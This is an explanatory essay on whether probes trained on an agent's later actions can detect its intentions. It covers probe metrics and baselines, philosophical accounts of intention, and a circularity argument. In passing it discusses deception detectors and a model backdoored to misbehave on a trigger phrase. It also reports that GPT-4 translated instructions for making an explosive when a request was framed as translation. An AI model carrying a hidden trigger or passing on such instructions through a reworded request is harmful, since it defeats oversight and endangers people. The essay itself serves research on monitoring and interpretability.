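# Can a probe trained on an agent's later actions detect its intentions?

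## Probes, labels and agents that cannot report their plans

A neural network takes in a camera image or a sensor reading as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network turns the list it receives into a new one, and the last layer produces the output, such as a word, a chess move or a motor command. The numbers in between are the network's activations. Nobody designs them to be readable, and a large network may produce many thousands of them at every step. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train, after training the network itself, to read one chosen property from those activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes to study what each layer contributes. According to the review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), language researchers had begun similar work a year earlier, mostly to find out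 how much grammar a network learns from text.

More recently, researchers have applied probes to agents, which are systems that choose one action after another in pursuit of some result. They use the probes to predict what an agent will do next or to identify its goal. A language model can at least write down its reasoning, but a network that plays a board game or steers a robot cannot, so researchers label its internal states by what it later does or by a goal they infer from its actions. It is not yet known whether a probe trained on such labels detects an intention or only predicts a movement.

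### Training and testing a probe

Suppose a neural network is driving a delivery robot down a corridor towards a fork. The left branch leads to a charging dock and the right branch to a store room. Researchers want to know, while the robot is still a few metres from the fork, which way it will turn.

They begin by collecting activations. They let the robot make, say, a thousand trips, and at the same spot before the fork they save the activations of one layer as a list of numbers, *z*. Then they attach a label to each saved list, the answer that the probe has to learn to reproduce. Here the label is "left" or "right", according to the corridor that the robot entered a few seconds later. Next they fit the probe. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

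*s* = *w* · *z* + *b*

A fitting procedure adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until trips labelled "left" tend to get high scores and trips labelled "right" tend to get low ones. (With more than two labels, each label has its own set of weights, and the probe picks the label with the highest score.) The robot's own network does not change throughout. The researchers then test the probe on trips held back from the fitting, because a probe with thousands of weights could otherwise succeed by memorising its examples.

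Researchers prefer linear probes because a more powerful classifier might compute the answer itself from raw information in the activations. Its success would then reveal more about the classifier than about the network. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the activations, so it can compute much less on its own.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, applied this method to π0.5, an open-source robot controller that takes in images and a written instruction and outputs movements. They passed 300 recordings of successfully completed tasks through the controller and saved its activations at each time step. Their label was the fraction of the task remaining, 1 − *t*/*T*, where *t* is the time elapsed and *T* is the length of the recording. They fitted a linear probe on 80% of the data and used the rest to set an alarm threshold. On a new run, the monitor compares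 the probe's reading with how far an average successful run would have got by then, and raises an alarm if the robot is too far behind. For detecting failures, the monitor scored 0.788 on six simulated tasks and 0.78 on six real ones. Producing the labels required no human judgment, but they could be computed only after a run ended, because *T* is unknown until then.

### Scores and baselines

The figure 0.788 is an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2025) derives this interpretation. At the fork, the AUROC is the chance that the probe gave a random trip that ended on the left a higher score than a random trip that ended on the right. Guessing yields 0.5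 and perfect separation yields 1.0, as *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) shows for medical tests.

Because AUROC always compares one case of each kind, it does not depend on how common each kind is, whereas plain accuracy depends on it heavily. If the robot turns left on 95 trips out of 100, a "probe" that always answers "left" is 95% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5. AUROC can still make a probe look better than it is. A high value is unsurprising when most of the negative cases are easy, as *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) illustrates with pictures that do or do not contain a cat. Suppose that on most right-going trips the robot has already begun to swing right when the researchers save its activations. The probe will score well overall but may be useless on the trips where the robot is still driving straight ahead,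 which are the trips people would want it for.

Where there are several labels and some are rare, researchers often report macro F1 instead. For the label "left", precision (*P*) is the share of the probe's "left" answers that were correct, and recall (*R*) is the share of left-going trips for which the probe answered "left". The F1 score for a label is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low if either is low, and macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all labels. The probe that always answers "left" gets an F1 of 0.97 for "left" and 0 for "right", so its macro F1 is about 0.49. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that the common justification for macro F1, that it treats all classes equally, holds only loosely, because precision on one label still depends on how many cases of the other labels the test set contains. The paper also notes that a second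 formula has the same name and that the two can differ by as much as 0.5, so it is worth checking which one a reported macro F1 uses.

Neither number means much without a comparison. Belinkov imagines an experiment that ends with a score of 87.8 and asks what to compare it to. Researchers have used the score from always giving the most common label, the score of a probe on a copy of the network with random weights, and the score of a probe trained on randomly assigned labels, which it can learn only by memorising. For predictions about agents, the most informative comparison is with a baseline probe, which learns the same labels but receives only what an outside observer could see. At the fork, that might be the robot's position, speed, battery gauge and whether it is carrying a parcel. If the robot nearly always recharges when the gauge drops below 20%, the baseline probe will predict its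 turns very well from the gauge, and we learn nothing more from an activation probe that does equally well.

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran this comparison on agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Their predictors were larger networks, not linear probes, but the logic is the same. A prediction counted as correct only if it got all of the agent's next five actions right. For MuZero, a program that simulates possible continuations before each move, a predictor that saw only the current state and action succeeded 40% of the time. Given the simulated continuation that MuZero had explored most, it succeeded 87% of the time. That gain is easy to interpret because the extra input was an explicit plan. Two other agents had no built-in planner, and for them the hidden activations brought only a moderate improvement,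 which Chung and colleagues could explain in two ways. The activations might hold a plan, or they might only describe the puzzle in a form that the predictor could learn from more easily than the raw state.

Results for language-model agents are mixed on whether activation probes outperform monitors that see only behaviour or text. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) uses probes to stop hopeless episodes early. On one shopping task, the saving was 41.6% with an activation probe and 9.9% with a monitor that saw only the agent's behaviour. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) studies agents under attack through the text they read. Activation probes recovered a signal before the agent acted, but a competent baseline trained on the text alone matched them.

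Even a clear margin over the baseline should be described carefully, because a network computes its activations from its inputs and cannot add information about the world that the inputs lacked. When an activation probe beats the baseline, the network has either put the relevant information into a form that a small classifier can use or kept a trace of earlier observations that the baseline never received. A baseline with more history and capacity can shrink the margin, so the result always depends on how hard the researchers tried to make the baseline good.

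### Where the labels come from

The discussion so far has assumed that the labels are correct. That is reasonable for the location of a box or the tense of a verb, which anyone can check by looking at the picture or the sentence. An intention is harder to check, even in a system that uses language. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples they would need to test a detector of strategic deception, because labeling an example as deceptive requires a claim about what the model believes and wants. One of their cases is a model that its developers trained to misbehave whenever a trigger phrase appears. The transcript alone does not show whether the model is deceiving somebody or executing a conditioned reflex.

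Language models offer a partial solution. Many of them write out a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. Smith and colleagues regard labels drawn from it as sound for current models, though perhaps not for future ones. A Sokoban player writes no such text, and neither does the delivery robot, whose network outputs wheel speeds. A controller such as π0.5 does take instructions in words, but an instruction records what a person asked for, and it is the same whether or not the controller is about to follow it.

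Researchers commonly use two substitutes. One is the future-action label, which they assign by looking at what the agent did later in the same episode. For the robot, they can usually read the label from the next few seconds of a recorded trip. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), a study of a Sokoban player, assigned its labels only after the whole episode was over. The other substitute is a reward function, a rule that scores situations or actions and so expresses what the agent seems to pursue. Researchers can infer one from a record of the agent's choices, using methods known as inverse reinforcement learning, and use it to label the agent's internal states. After a month of trips, they might conclude that the robot puts a full battery ahead of a prompt delivery, and label its states accordingly.

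Future-action labels are easy to collect in large numbers, and two people who label the same trips will agree. But the labels record only which corridor the robot entered. A reward function is inferred from the same record of behavior, plus assumptions about how the agent chooses, even though it sounds closer to a goal.

### Reading an objective before the agent acts on it

A prediction of an agent's actions is useful only if it comes early enough for someone to intervene. Chung and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose network might decide to run a red light to save a few minutes. Predicting the next action is enough in that case, but Paul Colognese's 2023 proposal, *High-level interpretability*, aims to detect an AI's objectives. He defines an internal objective as the criterion that an agent's action-selecting machinery uses to pick actions that lead to its target outcome.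 An overseer who could read that criterion would know the target outcome in advance and could "intervene before the model takes dangerous actions". A companion post, *Towards a solution to the alignment problem via objective detection and evaluation*, proposes detecting every objective the system has, judging whether pursuing any of them would end badly, and, if so, shutting the system down before an irreversible outcome. Colognese thinks watching behaviour is not enough, partly because a system with the wrong objective might behave well for as long as good behaviour serves that objective.

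Colognese illustrates this with a network that steers a mouse through a maze. To take the right path without backtracking, the network has to use the location of its target, so that location should be readable from its activations before the mouse arrives. He trained probes on three networks: one that had learned to reach a piece of cheese, one that had learned to head for the top-right corner wherever the cheese was, and one with random weights. As he had predicted, the cheese's location was easier to read from the cheese-seeking network than from the other two, in the middle and later layers. The labels for these probes came from the picture of the maze, not from the mouse's later moves. But Colognese grants that a network that avoids cheese also has to keep track of where it is, so a readable location doesn't show whether the network is seeking the cheese or avoiding it. In *Propositional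 Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers draws a more general distinction between believing something and having it as a goal. An AI system that believes an earthquake has happened is in a very different state from one that has an earthquake as its goal, though both states concern the same event.

For the delivery robot, the overseer's hope depends on two questions. The first is what a successful probe has detected. Suppose the probe predicts the correct corridor on 98% of held-out trips and beats a good baseline by a wide margin. It may have detected a commitment to reach the dock or, equally, something that regularly comes before a left turn, such as a steering command in preparation.

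The second question is whether the probe could detect that a robot means to go right when it goes left for now. The robot might be taking a parcel to the store room and stop to charge on the way, or somebody might be standing in the right-hand corridor and the robot will come back when they have gone. In both cases it plans to reach the store room, but its next movement is towards the dock. Any such trips in the training data were labelled "left".

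## What an intention is, beyond a prediction of what the agent will do

Whether the robot's probe has found a commitment to reach the dock or only a sign of the coming turn depends on what a commitment is. Philosophers disagree about that, but most distinguish a commitment from a prediction. In *Intention* (1957), G. E. M. Anscombe uses the sentence "I am going to fail this exam" to show that the same words can express either one. The speaker may be estimating her chances, or she may have decided to hand in a blank paper. One explanation of the difference is that a prediction is backed by evidence and an expression of intention by reasons for acting. According to the University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, Anscombe does not press that explanation at first, apparently because it relies on a distinction she takes up only later.

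Her best-known illustration, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* also describes, is about shopping. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he puts into his basket. If the detective has written "eggs" and there are no eggs in the basket, the detective has made a mistake and can correct it with a pencil. If the shopper's own list includes eggs and he has bought none, crossing out the word will not help, because the mistake lies in what he did. An intention is like the shopper's list. When someone intends to do a thing and fails, the act has gone wrong, and no forecast need have been mistaken. (If he has changed his mind about the eggs, the old list no longer counts.)

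Researchers treat a probe's output like the detective's list, as a record to correct when it doesn't match what the agent does. If the probe predicts that a robot will go left and it goes right, the fitting procedure corrects the probe. The charge that such training is circular starts from this correction. But if the activations contain something like the shopper's list, a plan for what to do, the probe may have read it correctly on some of those trips, and the robot may have failed to carry it out.

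The robot cannot announce an intention, but for Anscombe that would not rule out its having one. She allowed that a cat stalking a bird has an intention, but denied that its crouch expresses it, since one might as well say that a car's stalling expresses its being about to stop. She also argued that when we call an action intentional, we mean that the question "Why?", in the sense that asks for the agent's reasons, applies to it. We do not mean that the action has some extra feature at the time. If she is right, researchers who search the activations for whatever makes a left turn intentional may be looking for something that does not exist.

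### Four accounts, applied to the probe

Gilbert Ryle reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. *The Concept of Mind* (1949) holds that words such as "vain" and "believes" describe what a person is liable to do in various circumstances, much as "brittle" describes what a glass would do if somebody struck it, and that they do not name hidden events behind the person's behaviour. On such a behaviourist or dispositional account, the robot intends to reach the dock if it would turn left when the way is clear, drive round a box and wait for a door to open. A successful probe has then found, at most, the mechanism responsible for the disposition, as a chemist might find what makes glass brittle. The label "left" records how the disposition showed itself in the circumstances of one trip.

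In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defends an interpretationist account, on which beliefs and other mental states are real patterns in what an agent does. He illustrates what makes a pattern real with a picture made of 900 black and white dots, which takes 900 bits to transmit dot by dot. If the dots form regular bars with a few stray specks, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits. For Dennett, that is enough to make the bars a real pattern, whether or not anyone has noticed them. Similarly, "It goes to the dock whenever the gauge is below 20%, except on these thirty trips" is much shorter than a list of a thousand turns, and it also helps to predict the next thousand.

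Dennett accepts the strange consequence that there need be no deeper fact about which of two observers has described a woman's real beliefs. The observers may summarise the woman, Ella, differently, and both may predict her well over the years while tolerating different errors. One expects her to kill herself and the other does not. If she does, the observer who was wrong may treat the miss as noise, as his rival did when she ordered lobster instead of steak. Examining her brain in the last second would favour one of the two, but Dennett does not think it would refute the other's summary. By the same reasoning, a probe that detects the robot's turn a few seconds early provides a more accurate and more laborious way to predict the turn, but does not identify a fact that makes "it intends to reach the dock" true.

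David Lewis gave internal states a larger role. In papers from the early 1970s, he proposed defining mental terms together, by the typical causes and effects of the states they name. He compared this to a detective who describes what X, Y and Z each did in a murder plot before anyone knows who they are. On this functional-role account, the robot's intention is whichever state arises from a low battery and a stored location for the dock, and steers the robot there. Researchers who have checked a probe only against the corridor the robot takes have tested only one of these connections, the one from the state to the robot's movement.

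Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) distinguishes intentions from desires by the role they play. The robot could want both to charge and to deliver, even if it cannot do both. Once it forms an intention, it stops weighing the options, works out the means and rules out whatever conflicts with the plan. If the robot intends to reach the store room by noon, it should fit its charging stop around that and reject a detour that would make it late. It should also keep to the plan without reconsidering it at every junction, although a good enough reason may still change it. A steering command in preparation plays none of these roles, however well it predicts the turn. Bratman's account also applies directly to plans for later, such as a delivery that the robot puts off while it charges.

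The probe could find most if an intention is a distinct internal representation, because it could then read the intention directly. Dennett attributes the corresponding view of beliefs to Jerry Fodor, who holds that they are things in the head, as real as cells or viruses, and have the form of sentences in an inner code. Accurate prediction would not show that the probe had read a stored intention, because different processes can give nearly the same result. Dennett produced nearly the same striped picture by printing sharp bars and adding specks, and by starting with blurred clusters and repeatedly sharpening small patches at random. Similarly, a probe might score 98% because the network stores "dock" as its destination, or because the gauge, the parcel and the angle of the wheels each push it slightly to the left.

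### An agent that intends and never acts

The classic objection to behaviourism relies on imagined cases of pain. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *The Failure of Logical Behaviorism (Putnam)* explains that a logical behaviourist reduces "Johnny feels pain" to "Johnny has a certain cluster of behavioural dispositions", whereas most people would say that he has the dispositions because he feels pain. In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam imagines "super-spartans" who feel as much pain as anyone else but have learned to suppress every involuntary sign of it. They neither hop when they stub a toe nor snatch a hand from a hot stove. He then imagines people who have even given up talking about pain. If these cases make sense, pain cannot consist in a tendency to wince or complain.

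A delivery robot could have an intact network but a disconnected steering motor. At a fork, its activations match those of a working robot that is about to turn left, but it rolls straight on until it stops at the wall. Fodor's view implies that it intends to go left. Lewis could agree. He argued that a madman could be in pain even if his pain had none of the usual causes and effects, because the same state plays the usual role in the rest of the population. A behaviourist who looks only at conduct has to deny that the disconnected robot intends anything.

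A behaviourist's best reply is that she can appeal to dispositions as well as conduct, and a disposition exists even when nothing triggers it. A glass that nobody ever strikes is still brittle. The robot would turn left if someone reconnected the motor, and the super-spartans would wince if they lost their reason for hiding the pain. Dennett can give much the same reply, since he thinks that when we attribute beliefs, we are measuring dispositions of the brain and body.

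The reply runs into difficulty because "their reason for hiding the pain" refers to another mental state. The behaviourist then has to explain that state through dispositions too, and that explanation will probably mention further mental states. Lewis's method allows such references because it defines all the terms at once, but a behaviourist who wants to translate them one at a time can't use this solution.

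The behaviourist has a stronger case for intention than for pain. Someone can be in pain without ever showing it, but a state that would not lead to action under any circumstances is hardly an intention, and Bratman would have no reason to call it one. The behaviourist's reply does make the researchers' work harder, because a record of a thousand ordinary trips does not show what the robot would do with a repaired motor or a full battery. They have to change the circumstances and watch what it does.

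### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) defined this idea formally in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Suppose an agent does action *a* rather than an alternative *a*′. It intends an outcome *o* if *a*′ would be at least as good by the agent's own standard were *a*′ also guaranteed to bring about *o*. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would leave the garage alone if he could have the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still burn it down if the car were guaranteed to be destroyed anyway, so the car's destruction is a side effect, even though he foresaw it.

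Suppose a full battery is worth 10 to the robot and a prompt delivery is worth 4. If the robot turns left, it gets a full battery but delivers the parcel late, for a total of 10. If it turns right, it delivers the parcel promptly but doesn't charge, for a total of 4. A lamp in the left corridor comes on whenever something passes, which is worth nothing to the robot. For each outcome of turning left, we can now suppose that turning right would guarantee it too, and check whether turning right becomes at least as good as turning left.

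| Outcome guaranteed on the right turn | Value of turning left | Value of turning right, with the guarantee | Does the robot intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full battery | 10 | 14 | Yes |
| Contact with a charger | 10 | 14 | Yes, as a means to a full battery |
| Lamp comes on | 10 | 4 | No |

The formal version compares whole policies. Write π for the agent's policy, π̂ for an alternative, *U* for utility and *Y* for a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in *Y* if

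E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π̂, with *Y* held at the values it would take under π]

and no smaller set would do. Without that last condition the lamp would count as intended, because guaranteeing the battery and the lamp together also raises the right turn to 14. The condition also deals with joint reasons. Suppose that a full battery is worth only 5, and that the robot can return empty crates at the dock for another 5. Turning left is still worth 10. Guaranteeing either outcome alone brings the right turn to 9, and guaranteeing both brings it to 14, so the robot intends both. The full definition also limits each guarantee to particular circumstances. If a technician was going to charge the battery whatever the robot did, the robot does not intentionally cause the charging.

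Researchers seldom know what an agent values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition. They fix the outcome in advance and observe whether the agent changes its policy. For example, a technician could fit the robot with a full battery just before the fork. If the robot then turns right, it had been turning left to charge. If it still turns left, a full battery was not a sufficient reason for the turn. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for an agent that makes the best choice under every such change and switches policy only when it gains by doing so.

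They apply the test to published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the right-hand end of the level. One agent had trained only on such levels. When the experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course to collect the coin. On ordinary levels both agents run to the right and get the coin, so a future-action label would be the same for both.

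The behavioural version can mislead when the guarantee changes something else as well. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would know how. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have learned what the text was about only from the added sentence, in which case the definition gives the wrong answer. Or, they suggest, GPT-4 may have known all along, and the sentence led it to put being harmless ahead of being helpful. The same problem arises with the robot, since a technician who swaps the battery is also standing in the corridor, and the robot may turn to avoid her.

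Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts and set aside intentions for the future. When the robot is carrying a parcel to the store room and turns left to charge, their definition explains the turn but does not single out the delivery still to be made. They argue that the definition does capture commitment, because an agent that chooses a policy also chooses its later decisions. But a policy specifies only what the agent would do in each situation. The robot could have a policy without already holding a plan that rules out other options, which is what Bratman requires.

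### Objections to measuring goals at all

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can objectively measure whether an agent is pursuing a goal. Among behavioural measures, they mainly criticise one by MacDermott and colleagues (2024), which scores an agent by how well its actions fit the hypothesis that it is maximising some utility function. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. Every route is then equally good, so searching looks the same as wandering. They acknowledge that the measure has a rule for goals the agent cannot affect, but think harder cases depend on how one models the situation. With two mice, the mathematics also becomes difficult, because each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

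Their objection about granularity matters more for the probe. A mouse may want cheese, this particular piece of cheese, or just something to eat. Similarly, the robot may be heading for the dock, a full battery, the left-hand corridor or a place away from people, and the label "left" fits all of these goals. Inferring reward functions from behavior poses the same problem, because many reward functions fit the same behavior. Experiments can narrow the possibilities. If researchers move the dock into the right-hand corridor and the robot follows it, they can rule out the left-hand corridor as its goal. But each experiment can only distinguish between goals that the researchers thought to compare.

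Looking inside the agent brings other problems. Different systems may pursue the same goal through different internal states, and a single system may have several ways of doing so. Part of the goal may also lie outside the agent. A mouse may learn to find cheese while representing only that it is looking for something yellow, and a probe would then find "yellow" rather than "cheese". Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and gave a second classifier the raw weights of each network. The classifier did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned.

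This result is stronger evidence against a universal goal detector than against the robot's probe. Separately trained networks can store the same thing in different places, but the robot's probe reads only one network. The point about several routes to one goal does apply to the robot, since a probe trained on one route may miss another. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures describe how well a formal model fits an agent, and they would prefer to watch agents in realistic simulations. They do not object to the measures as practical tools, provided researchers state their assumptions. Researchers can therefore still investigate whether a particular internal state functions as an intention in this robot without first deciding what the robot really wants.

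### Three tests for a state that represents an intention

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes three criteria for deciding whether activations represent a property of a network's input, such as whether a word is a noun. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. The criteria need some adapting for the robot's coming turn, because it is not a property of the robot's input.

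The state must carry information about the action. Harding measures this as *I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*), which is how much knowing the activations *h* reduces uncertainty about the label *Z*. If the robot turns left half the time, the initial uncertainty is one bit. A probe's expected loss is at least the remaining uncertainty, so an expected loss of 0.15 bits means the activations carry at least 0.85 bits about the turn. A steering command in preparation would easily meet this requirement.

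The robot must **use** the information when it acts. Researchers can test this with an intervention that lowers every plausible probe's confidence about left versus right, but leaves the readings of probes for position, battery level and so on unchanged. If the robot then chooses worse, it was using what they removed. The other readings must stay the same because one set of activations can carry several kinds of information. Harding's example is a language model that has to choose between "wave" and "waves" after "The man with the children". Erasing information about whether the nouns are singular might also scramble information about the grammatical structure, and researchers would then wrongly attribute all the model's errors to the first loss. Which probes count as plausible remains an open problem. For an intention, it makes sense to also require that changing the state from "left" to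 "right" sends the robot to the store room by a sensible route.

**Mismatch.** It must be possible for the state and the action to fail to match. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind? (2024)* points out that the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict notion of information rules this out, because a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. Harding avoids the problem by measuring information across many cases, which allows for error in any one of them. *Representation in large language models (2025)* drops this criterion because, it argues, representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. There is a separate reason to keep it for intentions. In Harding's cases a mismatch means that the network has misread its input, whereas when Anscombe's shopper puts the wrong things in his basket, his list is correct and the mistake is in his action.

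A researcher could test this at the fork by pushing the robot towards the right-hand corridor. If the state only forecasts where the robot will end up, it should change to "right" as the push takes effect, whereas an intention to reach the dock should stay at "left" while the robot steers back. If erasing the state also stops the robot from steering back, the state was guiding the movement. If the robot changed its plan instead, the reading would switch to "right" and the robot would carry on that way.

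A simple controller that stores a heading and corrects any drift could pass all three tests. Harding regards the original criteria as building blocks rather than necessary and sufficient conditions, and the same caution applies to the adapted ones. Anyone who accepts Bratman's account will also want evidence that the state persists when other options appear and that it changes what else the robot is prepared to do.

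## The circularity argument, premise by premise

Suppose the delivery robot's probe predicts the turn on 98% of held-out trips. The activations then carry information about what the robot will do. The circularity argument holds that the score cannot show anything more than that:

1. Researchers label a set of activations "intends to go left" because the robot later went left.
2. They fit the probe to reproduce that label.
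3. They validate the probe on held-out trips, which they have labelled in the same way.
4. Nothing else fixes what the probe measures.

Therefore, the probe's accuracy shows that the robot's later actions can be predicted from its activations, but not that the probe has detected an intention.

The first three premises describe a common procedure. In the Sokoban study by Bush and colleagues, one kind of label recorded the direction from which the agent would next step onto a given square, or "never" if it would not step there again. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000 from different levels, labelling both sets by the same rule. But they also intervened on the activations, so the fourth premise is not true of their study.

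The argument limits only what researchers may claim from the probe's score. It does not show that the probe missed the robot's intention, or that no probe trained this way could detect one.

### Definition, validation and double dipping

People who call this procedure circular may have any of three complaints in mind, and each needs a different remedy.

One complaint is that a researcher could define "intends to go left" as "goes left within the next ten seconds". That would be a form of operationalism, which the physicist Percy Bridgman introduced in 1927. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) quotes his claim that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On the ten-second definition, a probe that predicts the turn has by definition detected the intention. But suppose the robot heads for the dock, finds the left-hand corridor blocked and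 turns right. By the same definition it never intended to go left, so it cannot have failed to do what it intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* lists a general version of this objection, that operationalism makes every measuring operation automatically reliable. Operationalism also multiplies concepts. Bridgman held that length measured with rulers and length measured by timing electromagnetic pulses were, strictly speaking, different concepts, and a ten-second intention and a sixty-second intention would be too.

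Most researchers do not define intention like this, but they may still validate a probe against the criterion they trained it on, which is fine if they claim only that it predicts that criterion. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. A psychologist who claims only that the test predicts sweating needs no other evidence. If she claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, her colleagues can reasonably ask whether it measures academic ambition instead, and the correlation does not show which it measures. Similarly, a score of 98% fully supports the claim that the probe predicts the robot's turns. The argument becomes circular only when researchers offer the same score as evidence that the probe reads intentions.

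The remaining complaint is statistical. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, warned brain researchers against "double dipping", or using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of a treatment that leaves the average activity of a group of neurons unchanged. Researchers then split the neurons by their activity before the treatment and find that the quiet ones have become more active. Some of those neurons were quiet only by chance and would have become more active without any treatment. A simulation from the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, shows the same effect in brain imaging. It selected a brain region by comparing conditions A and D, then used the same data to compare A with B. The true difference between A and B was zero, but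 the analysis found a significant one (p < 0.01). Using independent data to choose the region removed the distortion.

The mistake was common. Begley reports in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer* that Kriegeskorte's team found it at least once in 57 of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in one year.

The same mistake is easy to make with probes. Suppose the robot's activations contain no information about its next turn. Researchers who try 40 layers at 50 points before the fork have 2,000 probes. If they test each one on the same 100 trips, and the probes' errors are independent, the best will score about 67% by luck. On a fresh set of trips, it would score about 50%.

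Testing the probe on new trips prevents double dipping but doesn't address the other two objections. Researchers still label each trip by the corridor the robot entered. If that is a poor guide to what the robot intended, the new labels will be as unreliable as the old ones, and the probe will be marked correct when it repeats their errors.

Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, uses "circular" in a different sense, to describe studies that inadvertently present existing knowledge as a new discovery. He estimates that the problem has affected more than 3,000 studies of brain networks in a decade, and recommends testing every proposed discovery against a benchmark model that already includes what is known. For the robot, a baseline probe serves as this benchmark.

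### How thermometers outgrew the sense of touch

The first premise is true, since the researchers assigned the label based on what the robot did later. But a label can pick out a state without defining it. People made useful thermometers long before they had a good theory of temperature, starting with little more than the observation that some things feel hotter than others.

*Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture slides on Hasok Chang's book of the same name, describes a problem with measuring temperature. People infer a quantity they can't observe directly from one they can, such as the height of a column of mercury. The inference requires a law that connects the two. To check that law, they would have to compare the height of the mercury with the temperature, which they have no independent way of knowing. Researchers who want to know how a probe's score relates to an intention have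 the same problem.

This was a practical problem for instrument makers. They could mark 0 at the melting point of ice and 100 at the boiling point of water, then divide the distance between them evenly. When a mercury thermometer made this way read 50, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one filled with water read 26. All three agreed at 0 and 100, the two points the makers had used to mark them.

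In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to settle which liquid was best for thermometers by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the temperature should be. When the calculation gave 40, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he favoured mercury. But the calculation assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton rejected that assumption, and nobody could check it without a good thermometer.

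Henri Victor Regnault used a more modest test in the 1840s. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer is accurate, thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When his air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354.0°C. Air thermometers stayed within about 0.3°C of each other, even when he filled them with air at different densities. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) points out that Regnault had shown the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, but had not proved it was correct.

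Cronbach and Meehl also use the thermometer as an example of a measure that came to be trusted more than the criterion first used to check it. That criterion was touch, and mercury would have been of no interest if it had not risen when things felt hotter. But different observers agreed on the reading, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and the pressure of a gas rose almost in a straight line with it. Eventually, a theory of moving particles explained why mercury expands. By then, touch had become a minor and unreliable source of evidence. They argue that the same thing happened with intelligence tests. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's test because its results tended to match teachers' judgments. By 1955, if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists kept the score and looked for whatever had affected his schoolwork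 or the teachers' opinion.

So a probe trained on corridor labels could become more trustworthy than the labels. If somebody pushes the robot to the right and the probe still reads "left", we might well trust the probe over the corridor as evidence of what the robot intended. But people came to trust the thermometer that much by checking it against gas pressures and the melting points of materials other than ice, none of which were used to calibrate it. Testing a probe on held-out trips is like checking a thermometer against more reports of hot and cold, which would show only that it predicts what people report.

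The comparison with thermometers is also too favorable to the probe in one respect. Nobody could adjust how mercury expands to match what people felt, so its agreement with touch was a discovery, whereas the fitting procedure adjusts the probe's weights to match the labels. This matters most when the labels are wrong. If the robot's wheels slip at random on a few trips and it ends up in the wrong corridor, nothing in the earlier activations distinguishes those trips, so the probe cannot learn the errors and may become a better guide to the intention than its labels. But if the robot visits the dock on its way to the store room, the activations probably do distinguish the trip, and the probe learns to output "left".

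### What the probe responds to

Researchers do fit the probe to reproduce the label, but that does not determine what the probe responds to. Many different states of the robot precede a left turn, and the fitting procedure uses whichever of them help predict the label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on measurement quotes a definition by Denny Borsboom, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. This definition does not mention training, so a probe trained on corridor labels could qualify as a valid measure of intention without anybody knowing it.

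Borsboom's definition is easy to satisfy, though. If an intention to reach the dock produces a steering command and the probe reads that command, variations in the intention cause variations in the score, as the definition requires. We would still want to know what score the probe gives when the robot steers left for some other reason, such as a box in its way.

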